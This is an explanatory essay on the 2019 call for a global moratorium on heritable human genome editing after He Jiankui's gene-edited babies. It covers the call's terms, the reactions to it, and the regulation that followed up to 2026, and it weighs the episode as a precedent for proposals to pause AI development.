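# The 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing as a precedent for AI pause proposals

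## The gene-edited babies of 2018 and the text of the 2019 call

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy, so that the change can pass to the child's descendants. In November 2018 a Chinese biophysicist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of the first gene-edited children. Four months later, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries asked all nations to halt the practice for a limited time, in a *Nature* commentary titled "Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing". The first author, Eric Lander, headed the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a genetics research centre.

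Campaigners for a pause in AI development cite the halt on heritable editing as proof that a society can hold back a dangerous technology. Others cite the same history as a warning that such pauses bind no one or never end. The strength of both arguments depends largely on what the 18 signatories proposed, which was narrower and more conditional than the word "moratorium" suggests.

### Somatic and germline editing

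Biologists distinguish the germline (sperm, eggs and early embryos, whose DNA the next generation inherits) from the somatic cells that make up the rest of the body. Somatic editing treats a patient, for example by correcting blood cells in someone with sickle-cell anaemia, and any damage from a mistake is limited to that person. An edit to an embryo should end up in every cell of the resulting child, including the child's own eggs or sperm. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, one of the 18, points out in the Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) that germline editing is done on cells, when there is not yet a patient.

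In December 2015, the committee that organised the first international summit on human gene editing, in Washington, set out its reasons for treating heritable changes differently in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). It began with technical hazards. The editing tool may cut DNA in the wrong place (an off-target edit), or it may change only some of the embryo's cells, leaving the child with a mix of edited and unedited cells (mosaicism). Better tools would not solve the other problems the committee listed. It is hard to predict how a changed gene will behave across all the people who will carry it and the environments they will live in. A change that has spread through a population would be hard to remove and would not stay inside one country. Permanent enhancements for some people could deepen inequality. The committee also raised the moral question of whether anyone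 should alter human evolution on purpose. The point about borders did much to shape the 2019 proposal, since it gives other countries a stake in one country's decision.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. His volunteers were couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He Jiankui wanted to give their children resistance to HIV in later life, so he used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. *First gene-edited babies claimed in China* (Marchione, 2018) explained that the aim was not to stop fathers infecting their children, because drugs kept the men's infections suppressed and simple precautions dealt with the small remaining risk.

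By his account, the team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 embryos in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins. The edit changed both copies of CCR5 in one girl but only one copy in the other, which leaves the second girl open to HIV infection. The team knew this before transferring the embryo. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marchione that the second girl had almost nothing to gain and bore all the unknown risks. Scientists who examined the data also saw signs that at least one twin was a mosaic. Even a flawless edit would have carried risks, because people without working CCR5 genes are more likely to catch West Nile virus and to die from influenza.

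News of the babies broke on 26 November 2018, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui spoke there on 28 November and disclosed that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers called the procedure irresponsible and cited an inadequate medical reason, a poor protocol, a failure to protect the research subjects and a lack of transparency. David Baltimore, who chaired the committee, had already told the summit that he saw a "failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", which he blamed on too little openness.

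The secrecy was only partial. Cohen (2019) reported in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* that He Jiankui's publicist had listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on. Craig Mello, another Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello objected that the edit met no real medical need and endangered the child, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this". Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent most of an hour telling He Jiankui that the plan was wrong, and assumed afterwards that the argument had worked. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, said he had also advised against it. A Stanford review later cleared Porteus and Quake.

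None of these people made the plan public. Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, argued that they should have, but conceded that it was unclear whom they could have told. Porteus had considered reporting the plan but did not know where to go. Baylis rejects that defence, saying that any major newspaper would have taken the call. The episode is evidence against the simple account of He Jiankui as a lone rogue whom nobody could have seen coming. Many well-placed scientists disapproved, and several told him so face to face, but their private objections did not stop him.

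### The pause of 1974

Baltimore's remark carried some weight because he had helped build the tradition of self-regulation that he now said had failed. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this "recombinant" DNA could turn a harmless gut bacterium into a dangerous one. Paul Berg of Stanford, who had put off an experiment of his own after a colleague warned him of the risk, gathered a small group in April 1974 that included Baltimore. Their open letter, published that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had considered the hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, these experiments involved either giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked or joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small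 rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed the pause. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where the participants decided, though not unanimously, that the work should continue under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976 and relaxed many of them in the light of later experience. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the original fears were greatly overstated.

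That pause was easier to keep than a worldwide halt on heritable editing would be, for two reasons. The letter promised a conference, so everyone who stopped work knew when the question would come up again. The NIH also paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could cut off funding to a laboratory that broke the rules. No single funder had that kind of control over the world's fertility clinics in 2018.

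Berg signed the 2019 call, but Baltimore did not. Baltimore told Cohen (2019, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*) that he saw no need for a moratorium, although he agreed that germline editing was neither safe nor medically justifiable at the time.

### Why the 2015 statement no longer seemed enough

Baltimore chaired the committee that wrote the 2015 summit statement, and Berg, Lander and Baylis were members. The committee said that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved" and "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Clinical use meant both treatment and research trials that lead to a pregnancy, but laboratory work could continue.

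Lander and the other signatories gave five reasons in 2019 for thinking this inadequate:

1. He Jiankui had gone ahead and made edited babies anyway.
2. Scientists who apparently knew of the work had not done enough to stop it.
3. Interest in using the technique for genetic enhancement, rather than to prevent disease, was growing.
4. Some commentators read later expert statements as weakening the requirement of broad societal consensus.
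5. Nobody had created a mechanism for international discussion of whether, and when, heritable editing might be acceptable.

The documents support the last two well. After condemning He Jiankui, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit wrote that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". Their criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not consensus. Greely, who was not very enthusiastic about a moratorium, thought the omission was a self-inflicted wound, because readers could easily conclude that the public might comment but scientists would decide. The 2015 committee had asked the national academies to create a mechanism, in the form of a continuing international forum, but its successor in Hong Kong was still calling for one three years later.

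The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the fact that He Jiankui ignored the 2015 conditions does not establish that firmer wording would have stopped him. There is some evidence that it might have. On the eve of the Hong Kong summit, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked him about the principles in two expert reports, from 2017 and 2018, that had left open the possibility of heritable editing under strict criteria. He replied that he had complied with all of them. Musunuru takes this to mean that He Jiankui had used the conditions as a checklist, and that a plain moratorium would have been more effective. Charo, who helped write the 2017 report, finds it hard to believe that he would have given up because a committee had called for a prohibition. Neither can prove their view, and He Jiankui's own account is weak evidence because he gave it while under attack.

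### What the signatories asked for

The commentary called for a "global moratorium on all clinical uses of human germline editing" (quoted in Dev and Heinig, *Scientists Call for International Moratorium on Heritable Gene Editing in Humans*). For a fixed period, which the signatories suggested should be five years, no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, egg or sperm. Governments would use the time to debate the question and build an international framework. Afterward, each country could make its own decision, but before permitting a particular use, it would have to announce its intention, consult other countries, evaluate the proposal openly and establish broad agreement within its own society. A coordinating body, perhaps under the World Health Organization (WHO), would discuss proposals from countries considering a specific edit. The WHO had just formed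 an advisory committee on genome editing, which was due to hold its first meeting the following week.

The 2019 call kept both of the 2015 conditions and added a procedure. The earlier wording had left vague whose consensus was required. The 2019 call specified the consensus of the nation that wants to go ahead, and gave other countries a right to be notified and heard.

The proposed moratorium had wide exemptions. Researchers could still edit embryos, eggs and sperm in the laboratory as long as nobody transferred the result to a uterus, and it did not cover somatic treatments. Press reports sometimes blurred these limits. Time opened by describing a halt to all studies that edit human eggs, sperm or embryos, but corrected this later by quoting Francis Collins, the NIH director and a supporter of the call, who described "a very narrow prohibition".

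The 2019 call also differed from an ordinary ban. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) defines a moratorium as a temporary suspension that ends on a date or when a stated event occurs, which makes an open-ended moratorium a contradiction in terms. The 2019 plan set a date for the end of its first stage and conditions for the end of its second. Those conditions might never be met, so the halt would in practice be permanent for a country that never reached consensus. The signatories accepted this. According to KFF Health News' *Call For World-Wide Moratorium On Gene-Edited Babies Exposes Ethical Divide*, they counted about 30 nations that already prohibited the practice, and those nations were free to keep their prohibitions permanently.

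The signatories preferred voluntary pledges to a binding treaty, mainly because they expected countries with different laws and cultures to reach different answers and thought them entitled to do so. Lander told Cohen that no one could "drag a country to jail", but "you can enforce by international opprobrium". Kaan and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would work, but they also give reasons to avoid a treaty. States may refuse to join or withdraw later, and negotiations can take so long that the science moves on before they finish. When the United Nations tried to agree on a declaration about human cloning, countries split according to their religious views and the research their scientists already had under way.

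Voluntary pledges bind only the governments that make them, and He Jiankui was an individual scientist. The commentary is good evidence of what its signatories wanted and how they meant the parts of their proposal to fit together. It does not show whether governments later made the pledges, or whether a pledge would have changed what happened in a private clinic.

Suppose, for example, that both members of a couple have sickle-cell anaemia, a severe disease caused by a fault in a single gene. Each parent has two faulty copies, so every embryo they conceive will have the disease, and the usual remedy, screening embryos for a healthy one, would not help. Lander told *Scientific American*, in "Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes", that he could see an argument for allowing germline editing for parents in roughly this position. Suppose also that all governments had made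 the pledge in the spring of 2019, and that the couple's own government wanted to help them.

Until the spring of 2024, the government could not license a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It could let scientists test the correction on embryos in the laboratory and support trials that edit the blood cells of living patients. In 2024 it would give public notice that it was considering this one use. International consultation would follow, preferably for two years according to Time, which takes the process to 2026. The government would also have to evaluate openly whether the edit reaches every cell of the embryo and leaves the rest of the DNA alone, and whether the need is still compelling if doctors can treat the child's blood after birth or the couple could use a donor's egg or sperm. It would then need broad agreement at home, after a discussion that included people with disabilities and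 religious groups as well as scientists. The signatories set no time limit for evaluating the proposal or reaching consensus. Either might run alongside the consultation or continue well beyond it.

The earliest lawful pregnancy would therefore begin about seven years after the pledge. The permission would cover only sickle-cell anaemia, so a second disease would need its own notice, evaluation and consensus. Other governments that still objected at the end of the two years could say so publicly but would have no veto.

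## How scientists, academies and campaigners received the call

Almost everyone who commented on the 2019 call agreed that nobody should yet try to make a gene-edited baby. They disagreed about whether to call this a moratorium, whether a moratorium would stop anyone, and whether the signatories had asked for too much or too little.

Opinion was similarly split before He Jiankui's announcement. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, compared 61 statements that scientific societies, ethics councils, companies and governments had issued since 2015. About two-thirds held that heritable editing was impermissible for the time being, but only nine expressly asked for a moratorium, and three expressly rejected one. Such statements are good evidence of what an organisation will say in public but poor evidence of whether a policy would work, and He Jiankui went ahead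 despite dozens of them. The reactions of March 2019 record the arguments well but have the same weakness. They also cannot show how many scientists held each view, because journalists, press offices and campaign groups chose whom to ask.

### Support from the National Institutes of Health

The most powerful supporter was Francis Collins, whose letter with the NIH policy adviser Carrie Wolinetz appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. Collins wrote that the "NIH strongly agrees" with an immediate ban, to last until nations could commit to international rules (Steenhuysen, 2019, *Experts call for halt to gene editing that results in 'designer babies'*). He usually opposes moratoriums, but he said this case was different because of the "philosophical and theological consequences of re-writing our own instruction book" (WHYY, *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*).

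The NIH gave up little by endorsing the moratorium. Schaefer (2019) pointed out in *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing* that US law already prevented the agency from funding clinical uses. Collins and Wolinetz also went somewhat further than the signatories. According to the Nature Institute, which has no connection with the journal *Nature*, they suggested that scientists should not assume a moratorium would be temporary.

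Some supporters were concerned about the wider field's reputation. Wei Wensheng of Peking University, one of the 18, told Cohen that the controversy should not overshadow the "rightful use" of CRISPR in somatic therapy. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell researcher who had proposed his own temporary moratorium in December 2018, told BuzzFeed News (*Genetically Engineered Babies Should Be Off-Limits For 5 Years*) that a moratorium carried almost no risk of impeding needed research.

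### The dispute over the word "moratorium"

Baltimore had called a ban "draconian" and "antithetical to the goals of science" even after the news about He Jiankui. He responded more mildly to the 2019 call, saying it was a shame that the signatories were "forcing the issue to become one of semantics". He said the summit organisers had deliberately avoided the word "moratorium" because people mistake a moratorium for a permanent ban and because one would be hard to reverse.

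George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium should last, who would decide when to lift it, and whether it would prompt legislators to prohibit all clinical work. The signatories had already proposed that it last five years and that each nation decide for itself when to lift it, but they could not answer the third question. The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh (2019) raised the same worry that October in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*, arguing that a moratorium might encourage countries to ban heritable editing or postpone it indefinitely. Collins's letter suggests this fear was reasonable, since Collins, the proposal's most prominent backer, was already warning people not to count on the moratorium ending.

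Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, had called for a moratorium in 2015 but declined to sign the 2019 call. She said it was "a bit late" in an interview that KFF Health News excerpted, and told NPR that she did not want to "drive people into hiding". BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* quotes her as preferring "strict regulation that precludes use" until scientists and society have resolved the outstanding issues. She objected that a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no path to responsible use.

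Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire of Dalhousie University replied in the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that Doudna's objection to an indefinite moratorium was something of a straw man, because the proposal was temporary. They were right about the first five years, but Doudna was right that the second stage had no fixed end. Her alternative had no end date either, and differed mainly in how it would be enforced. She told Scientific American that scientists who broke the rules should lose their funding, their laboratories and the right to publish. It is hard to see why those penalties would drive fewer people into hiding than a pledge between governments would.

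Helen O'Neill, a molecular geneticist at University College London, thought a moratorium redundant because many countries already forbade heritable genome editing, which in her view amounted to a global ban. She also expected it to do harm. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, she noted that many funders require research to be "clinically translatable". If they believed a moratorium had ruled out clinical use, they might stop paying for the laboratory work that the signatories had exempted. Her objection is more concrete than the complaints about tone, though neither she nor anyone else offered evidence of how funders would behave.

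Lander accepted that something like a moratorium was already in place. "Admit that we have a moratorium and embrace the M-word," he told Cohen. He called the argument over the word "boring" and said he wanted to "force the spotlight on what comes next", meaning getting nations to agree on how they would decide whether and when to go forward. He told the *Guardian*, in remarks that BioNews reprinted, that countries should not "do things secretly" but declare what they were thinking and be prepared for disagreement.

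That reply only partly answers O'Neill's argument. In a country with a clear ban, a moratorium adds little and could mislead. Schaefer warned that people might think existing bans would expire in five years, when none had a time limit. But many countries had no ban. Schaefer, who opposed the moratorium, conceded that it could do some good there, because researchers look for places with lax rules. An American fertility doctor had carried out part of the first "three-parent" IVF procedure, which uses a third person's mitochondria, in Mexico to take advantage of laxer rules.

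The signatories' description of the moratorium as a "voluntary pledge" also caused confusion. Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, said the phrase could cover two different arrangements. British insurers had voluntarily agreed to limit their use of genetic test results, and could withdraw at any time. Israel had chosen to pass a law imposing a moratorium on reproductive cloning, which binds everyone there. Prainsack thought the signatories meant that states should be free to choose a binding law like Israel's, and regretted that they had not said so.

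### Academies, the WHO and *Nature*

The presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society also published a letter in the same issue, which did not mention a moratorium. In a longer version, the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they said they shared the signatories' concerns and announced an international commission to define criteria for judging proposed clinical trials. They also restated the need for broad societal consensus "before making any decisions", a requirement the Hong Kong organisers had left out four months earlier. They took no position on whether countries should declare a moratorium. However, one of the three presidents, Victor Dzau, told Scientific American that he fully supported the commentary's proposals, so the lack of a position may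 reflect what the three institutions could agree to sign more than what their leaders thought.

The WHO's advisory committee met the following week and agreed that clinical use would be "irresponsible at this time", but it declined to endorse the call. Its co-chair Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, did not think a "vague moratorium" was the answer, Cohen (2019) reported in *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments*. The committee proposed a public registry of somatic and germline experiments, and wanted funders and journals to refuse unregistered work.

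Getz and Dellaire objected that the proposal was far from vague, and they were right about the text. According to BioNews' *WHO calls for global human genome editing research registry*, Hamburg also said that the committee was not calling for a permanent moratorium, but the 18 signatories had not asked for one. In July 2019, the WHO's *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* advised regulators and ethics authorities everywhere not to approve clinical applications. This was close to the first stage of the 2019 call, but it did not use the word "moratorium" or include the five-year limit.

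An editorial in *Nature* also suggested an open registry of approved laboratory studies, along with some means for scientists "to flag up potentially dangerous research", and questioned whether anyone could enforce a moratorium. *Scientific American* described the editorial as supporting the commentary, but Cohen noted that it gave no explicit endorsement.

### Critics who wanted more

Campaigners against heritable editing said the call did not go far enough. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian advocacy group, welcomed it as the minimum necessary step but wanted a binding international prohibition. Its *One Week Later* observed that the signatories, nearly all of them scientists, had given three sections to technical and medical questions and three paragraphs to social and moral ones. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign, called the proposal "part of a technocratic procedure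 for manipulating public opinion" that would end with heritable editing being allowed. It demanded a permanent ban, arguing that there was no medical need for the technology. *CLI Scientists Respond to Letter on Genetically Modified Children* (2019), from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, the research arm of an American anti-abortion group, also judged a temporary halt inadequate.

Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, attacked the signatories' premise that more research might settle whether heritable genome editing is safe. Newman held that animal experiments and studies of gene regulation had already settled the question by showing that nobody can predictably engineer an embryo. If he is right, only a prohibition makes sense, not a pause to prepare for a decision. Most of the scientists quoted in 2019 thought the method was unsafe at the time but expected it to improve.

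Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, thought a moratorium would be a good start if governments were serious about it. In her view, they would have to stop funding, patenting and reviewing work on heritable genome editing, set substantial penalties, and pay for public deliberation and research into the social effects. Paying for deliberation would address a gap in the 2019 plan, since a five-year pause does not produce a public debate unless somebody organises one.

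Jack Stilgoe of University College London said that people should welcome the moratorium only if it was a genuine attempt at dialogue, and not "an attempt by researchers to regain control of an uncontained controversy". Schaefer noted that the signatories wanted broad societal consensus before anyone used heritable editing, yet a small group of experts was proposing to halt it without that consensus. The two decisions differ somewhat, because a pause is easier to reverse than an inherited change. Still, people who might benefit from the technology would have to wait for it, and nobody had consulted them.

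### Whether a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui

Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, made the best-known practical objection. She said a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui because he "acted secretively and in breach of a clear scientific consensus". O'Neill agreed that He Jiankui had knowingly broken many rules, and noted that he took unpaid leave to work outside his university's control. Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute endorsed the call but also doubted its effectiveness.

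Later findings support them on the secrecy. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Chinese official investigation found He Jiankui had forged ethical review papers. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so his team had healthy people take the volunteers' blood tests. Guidelines from 2003 also ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they had no legal force, which weakens the inference that he would have ignored any rule. Doudna doubted that he had foreseen the consequences. He may well have expected praise. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the story.

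Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University, who had helped organise the Hong Kong summit, thought a transparent investigation followed by punishment would prevent more abuses than a moratorium. The two are compatible, and punishment works better when the rule is clear beforehand, but neither does much to deter someone who is confident of not being caught.

Norcross's objection is weaker when applied to the people around He Jiankui. He hid the work from the authorities, but dozens of outsiders knew about it. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier disclosure could have prevented the first pregnancy, or at least the later one, and note that the experiment ended as soon as the public learned of it. To encourage such disclosure, the signatories asked scientists to pledge publicly to "report any unsanctioned efforts that they become aware of". Lluis Montoliu, a Spanish geneticist, remarked that none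 of the scientists who had known of the experiment had signed the call.

Such a pledge might have changed what a confidant like Matthew Porteus did, although he would still have needed a place to report, which *Nature*'s editorial proposed. Norcross's argument is weaker against a moratorium backed by national law, a duty to report and an office to receive the reports. It also has little bearing on a clinic that wants to sell embryo editing openly, since its advertising would make it hard to hide.

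### The case for an "informed adaptive consensus"

Kaan and colleagues, who include Schaefer, made the fullest case against the moratorium two years later. Besides their doubts about a treaty, they describe a "bottom-of-the-barrel" scenario, in which countries that sign up lose researchers to countries with weaker oversight. They also fear that paperwork and public suspicion would discourage useful research in related fields. They find national laws unsatisfactory too, citing a survey of 18 countries that found general bans on clinical use, but some with exceptions and some too vague to follow. Legislators who write a rule while the science is still changing may find it as hard to amend as it was to pass.

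They propose an "informed adaptive consensus" instead. Scientists, clinicians and others directly involved would agree on what is acceptable for now and revise the agreement as knowledge improves. Governments would legislate only once expert opinion had matured. Until then, journals could enforce the agreement by refusing papers, funders by withholding grants, and companies and fertility clinics by declining to offer the service. This approach has precedents. Leading medical journals require authors to follow common ethical guidance, and hundreds of other journals have adopted the same rules. An international standard for clinical trials began as a set of guidelines, and most technologically advanced countries have since written it into their own regulations.

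The gatekeepers might have had some influence over He Jiankui, who wanted recognition enough to publish a paper on the ethics of germline editing in *The CRISPR Journal*, which later retracted it. But the proposal shares most of the weaknesses that Kaan and colleagues find in a moratorium. A private clinic in a permissive country needs neither grants nor publications, and He Jiankui had already defied one scientific consensus. Kaan and colleagues also overstate the moratorium's scope when they conclude that it would "halt any and all involvement" in germline editing and stop an area of science, because the 2019 call did not apply to laboratory research.

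Their plan is flexible, since experts can revise guidance faster than parliaments can amend laws, but it gives the first say to the people who do the work. Kaan and colleagues think this is right because those people know the most. They reject "broad societal consensus" as a standard, arguing that poverty and inequality shut much of the world out of any such debate. They also urge scientists who believe in the research to "focus the lay mind and media on the positive and not the negative", which is close to what Stilgoe had feared from the moratorium itself.

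## What happened between 2019 and 2026

As far as is known, no group of governments has made the pledge that the 2019 call asked for, and nobody has started another pregnancy with an edited embryo beyond the two that He Jiankui disclosed in Hong Kong. The restraint that campaigners point to therefore appears to be real, but it did not come about the way the 18 signatories had planned.

### The moratorium that some papers describe

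Some later papers describe the proposal as if states had adopted it. Smith (2024), in *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, wrote that He Jiankui's experiment led to "a 5-year international moratorium on human germline genome editing". Smith's only source for this is the *Nature* commentary, which proposed a moratorium but had no power to declare one. Smith was replying to three authors who, on Smith's reading, had drawn up criteria for future trials because the moratorium was about to expire. In 2019, Schaefer had warned of much the same confusion.

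Other writers were more careful. Kaan and colleagues wrote in 2021 only that a moratorium "has been advocated". In June 2026, Paul Knoepfler still argued in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* that "we need a temporary moratorium", which suggests that none was in force.

"Moratorium" is also used more loosely. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* uses it for US regulators' refusal to consider trials. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes an "informal moratorium" on editing human embryos and quotes Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, who called it a kind of "gentleman's agreement" among US academic laboratories. This informal moratorium was stricter than the 2019 call, but it did not extend to China, where researchers have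 used a newer editing method on embryos since 2017.

### Bans older than the call

The fullest count of national rules is *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), which covers 106 countries. Seventy prohibited heritable editing and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The other 31 had no clear position or no policy, and no country expressly permitted it. Fewer countries had rules on editing embryos purely for laboratory research: 11 permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions) and 56 had no policy. Baylis had signed the 2019 call, and two of her co-authors work for the Center, which campaigns for a binding ban, but the team published its data for others to check.

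The 2019 call had listed only about 30 nations with a prohibition. Governments are very unlikely to have passed 45 new bans in the nineteen months before the survey appeared. The survey covered guidelines, professional codes and treaties as well as statutes, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

Many of the bans are much older than the call. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine prohibits interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites the convention as evidence of a Western consensus. Britain regulates germline modification under a 1990 act that Parliament amended in 2008. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, a 2014 review, found that 13 of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells prohibited germline modification.

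In the United States, the main obstacle to heritable genome editing is a rider, a condition Congress attaches to the annual budget. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from acknowledging any application for a trial that would use an embryo with a heritable genetic change. A trial cannot lawfully begin until the FDA has received an application, so the rider blocks such trials without making heritable editing a crime. Congress first passed it in December 2015, more than three years before the call for a moratorium, and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

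Older rules have their own weaknesses. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most do not mention gene editing, because the technology did not exist when legislators wrote them. Some are also only guidelines. *Legal reflections* describes a survey of 39 countries in which 25 had a ban in legislation and four, including China, had one in guidelines.

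### He Jiankui's conviction and the new Chinese laws

In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. The court also revealed that a third edited child had been born. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that the charge came from the criminal law's article on unlicensed medical practice because breaking the 2003 guidelines on embryo research was not itself a crime.

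China then closed that gap. In May 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code, and that December it created a criminal offence of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos, which covers implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. New rules on ethical review followed in 2023. These are the clearest changes in law since 2019, and Zou and colleagues attribute them to the He Jiankui affair. They think the system still has weaknesses, chiefly that several agencies share responsibility and none leads.

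In July 2024 a Chinese national ethics committee issued guidelines that call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. They allow the question to be reopened once scientists have settled safety and effectiveness and there is "a broad social consensus". These conditions are nearly the same as those set by the 2015 summit and kept in the 2019 call, so it is impossible to tell from the wording which of the two documents, if either, influenced the committee. Zou and colleagues read the guidelines as more favorable to research than earlier Chinese policy.

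### What the expert bodies recommended

In March 2019 the US National Academies and the UK's Royal Society announced a commission, whose members came from ten countries. It published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in September 2020. The report set out a "translational pathway" to limited clinical use and required national and international governance to be in place first. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had asked for such a pathway in 2018.

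In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to one called "currently not permitted". This had no practical effect, since the guidelines barred heritable editing under either category. But some commentators saw the change as a step toward allowing it, and the word "currently" does imply that the prohibition is provisional.

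The WHO published its framework in July 2021. It is a guide to governance, though people sometimes describe it as a moratorium. Its advisory committee proposed ethical principles and ways to oversee all human genome editing, including somatic treatments. The committee left in place the WHO's 2019 advice that national authorities should not approve clinical uses of heritable editing. It also recommended a confidential channel for reporting illegal or unsafe experiments, which Matthew Porteus could have used in 2018 to report He Jiankui's plans.

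At the third international summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable because neither the safety standards nor the governance it would need were in place. Much of their statement covered somatic treatments, which had advanced quickly but at prices they considered unsustainable.

Between 2020 and 2023, the main expert bodies all advised against clinical use for the time being, but none asked governments for the pledge proposed in 2019. Their position on whether anyone may start a pregnancy differed little from the first five years of the 2019 plan. They left out the procedure of notice, consultation and national consensus that was to follow.

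### South Africa's reversal

South Africa came closest to testing that procedure. In May 2024 its health department published research ethics guidelines with a section on heritable editing, and Zou and colleagues found them more encouraging in tone than other countries' rules. Scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates objected and called for wider consultation. In 2025 the National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

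The council maintains that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act ever authorised heritable editing as a therapy. The act prohibits reproductive cloning, but lawyers disagree about whether that clause covers editing. At a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to heritable editing, citing a recent South African judgment on sex selection in IVF. The meeting did not decide whether to permit heritable editing.

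South Africa is now holding the sort of public discussion the 2019 signatories wanted. By their standards, it should have happened before the guidelines were issued, but it began after the complaints. The pressure came from researchers and patients, whereas the 2019 plan had relied on other governments to raise objections.

### Companies and a ten-year proposal

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a new ten-year moratorium. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that heritable editing is safe, the small number of cases that need it and the absence of an ethical consensus. The proposal grew out of a conference in Washington that March, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for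 a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). It has no legal force, and BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* describes it as guidance for legislatures.

Press and society reports again differed on what moratorium, if any, already existed. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* described extending a moratorium "first proposed" after He Jiankui's announcement, while Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, described the moratorium as "continued".

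By the autumn of 2025, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had announced plans to develop embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. The three organisations responded in November with ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They asked regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone pursuing heritable editing outside established frameworks, and wanted governments to prevent patients from travelling abroad for it.

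The November statement also made the end of the moratorium less definite. It would last until there was robust governance, a compelling medical reason for editing, and safety data from several generations of primates. Breeding and following several generations of monkeys could easily take more than ten years. The second stage of the 2019 plan was open-ended in the same way.

These organisations have an interest in the outcome. Their members develop somatic treatments, and they say that commercial embryo editing could make the public lose trust in the whole field. This interest helps explain why an industry group would ask for a ban on a related technology, but it does not make their safety argument wrong. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years.

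### Base editing in human embryos

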